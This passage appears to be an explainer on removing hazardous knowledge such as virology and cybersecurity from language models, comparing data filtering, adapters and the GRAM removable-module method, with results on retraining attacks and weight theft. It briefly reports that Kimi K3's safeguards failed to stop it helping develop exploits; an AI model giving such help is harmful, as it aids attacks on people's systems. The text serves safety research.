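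Refusals had added little protection in the predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, according to an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. K3 was well behind the best closed models at the time. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

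### Separate models for trusted users

Wei's dilemma assumes that everyone uses the same model. O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of the trade-off by making two models. It would filter the corpus, pretrain and anneal one base model, and then copy it. The original would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users, who might never notice the missing knowledge. The company would train the copy on the removed text and any other sensitive material, then offer it only to registered users such as biologists.

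This plan benefits from a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can learn the missing subject quickly from the right data. It also needs only one full pretraining run. But the company has to store and run every version, including those that few people use, and separate permissions for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics give eight combinations. The general version still has the limits of any filtered model, including the effect of search tools.

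A cheaper variant is to keep one filtered model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. The company can then attach the virology adapter only for virologists. However, adapters may be too small to learn a large subject, and they aren't trained to work together.

### Keeping sensitive knowledge in removable parts

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for producing many versions of a model from a single pretraining run. The team came mainly from Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. GRAM is meant to let developers reconfigure a model after training.

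The underlying idea, gradient routing, comes from a 2024 paper by Cloud and colleagues. In ordinary training, every piece of text can change every weight, so knowledge of virology spreads across the network. With gradient routing, the label on a piece of text determines which weights it can change. The developer can then confine what the model learns from virology papers to a chosen part of the network and delete that part later. A 2025 paper by Shilov and colleagues added a separate optimiser for each part. GRAM combines both techniques with modules for particular subjects, an idea from earlier work on language models.

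Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM leaves this core block in place and adds a much smaller module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is:

output = core(input) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(input)

Here mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. A virology module that is off contributes nothing, so the company can delete it without changing any other calculation. With four subjects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible configurations.

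In the main experiment, training followed these rules:

- On general text, the core always learned. In a fifth of the batches, the software also switched on a randomly chosen module and let it learn, so that the core would work equally well with modules on or off.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module made predictions together. The module always learned from the result, but the core and the other shared weights learned from only half the batches.
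- Modules for other subjects stayed off during virology text and learned nothing from it.

A developer can let the general weights learn from some sensitive text, although Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing them as frozen whenever the model reads such text. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but it also puts more knowledge of the subject in the weights that everyone can use. The developer can adjust this balance, from full separation to ordinary training.

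### How closely the modules imitate a filter

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on the synthetic children's stories, with a model of 26 million parameters. They scored it as they had scored filtering, by how much of its training the unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. On stories about deadlines, GRAM with its deadlines module off scored 0.61, and the filtered model scored 0.65. On topics whose modules were on, GRAM scored 0.95 and filtering 0.96. On the general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering 0.96.

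The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Together, they had only 1% as much text as the general corpus. The general corpus included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so a model couldn't do badly on virology merely because it had never seen a scientific paper.

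The team wanted five versions of the model, one with only general knowledge and four with one sensitive subject each. The next table compares ways to make them. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | Training compute, compared with one ordinary model | Weights to store | Removed subject after brief retraining |
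|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five separate runs | 5 times | 5 times | Mostly still missing |
| One filtered model, with a fully fine-tuned copy for each subject | Same | 5 times | Mostly still missing |
| One filtered model with adapters | Same | Slightly more | Mostly still missing |
| GRAM | Same | Slightly more | Mostly still missing |
| MaxEnt unlearning | Same | 5 times | Mostly restored |

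GRAM and the adapters both closely matched filtering on general text, on the subjects they kept and on the ones they removed. So the adapters, the simpler method, did as well as GRAM when a user needed only one sensitive subject, but GRAM did better when a user needed several. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, even though it had never trained with all of them on at once. The adapters interfered with each other when combined and made the model worse.

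The comparison also favoured the adapters because the sensitive datasets were small. A small adapter might not have enough capacity to learn far more virology. Roland and colleagues can't yet clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage over filtering was largest when many documents had no label. Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training text, a severe version of a problem that affects every subject filter. An unlabelled virology paper passes through a filter as general text, and the model learns from it.

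GRAM instead switches on every part of the model for unlabelled text and lets them all learn. The virology module has already specialised through the labelled papers. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, the module is probably already contributing much of the prediction, so much of the new learning goes into it rather than the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption. Deleting the module then removes knowledge that nobody had labelled as sensitive.

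With half the labels missing, models trained with filtering or with adapters scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, so they had learned nearly as much as a model with no safeguard. GRAM scored 0.60, which is still substantial, though part of that score reflects general English, as with the children's stories.

The result is relevant to missed documents, which limit how much any filter can remove. But like Rathi and Radford's random label flips, randomly hidden labels are an easier test than a real classifier's repeated mistakes. If a classifier always misses the same kind of document, the module may never learn to handle it, and absorption could fail on the documents the developer needs it for. Roland and colleagues haven't directly confirmed that absorption explains their result.

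### Larger models, theft and later training

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, those without a subject fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject but stayed close to it on everything else. GRAM's results were similar to filtering's at every size. The team did only one training run per method at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it kept was unusually high, which the team attributes to its training settings.

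Anthropic's summary reports that recovering the removed knowledge also became relatively harder as models grew. This result needs care because the attack used the same sample at every size, about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject. Relative to the training corpus, that sample was about a hundred times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. The attack was also weak, about 600 times shorter than the retraining in the biothreat study. Roland and colleagues describe it as a model of a limited adversary and expect longer retraining to bring back some of the knowledge, as it does with filtering.

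For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the model, which should then resist retraining about as well as a filtered one. With a closed model, the company keeps the modules on its servers, so someone who stole the complete weights would get the virology module and could leave it switched on. Filtering protects against that kind of theft, which was one of the advantages Wei acknowledged, but GRAM does so only if the company stores the modules separately and the thief gets only the core.

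GRAM also depends on someone deciding correctly who may use a module. Leaving a module out of the public version is a stronger guarantee than a refusal, because a jailbreak can't switch on one that isn't there. A user could still supply the missing facts in the prompt, though.

Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured loss, not whether a model could complete a harmful task, and they didn't include post-training. Instruction training or reinforcement learning might strengthen the separation between modules or spread the knowledge back into the core. The method would also make a large training run considerably more complex, and a mistake in such a run can be very expensive.

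GRAM doesn't solve the problem of where a dangerous subject ends, either. If general biology is enough for a strong model to give dangerous help, removing a narrow virology module will accomplish as little as Anthropic's narrow filters did, and putting all of biology in the module would take it away from ordinary users. GRAM could reduce the drawbacks of choosing the broader boundary, because a vetted scientist could still use the whole model without a second pretraining run.
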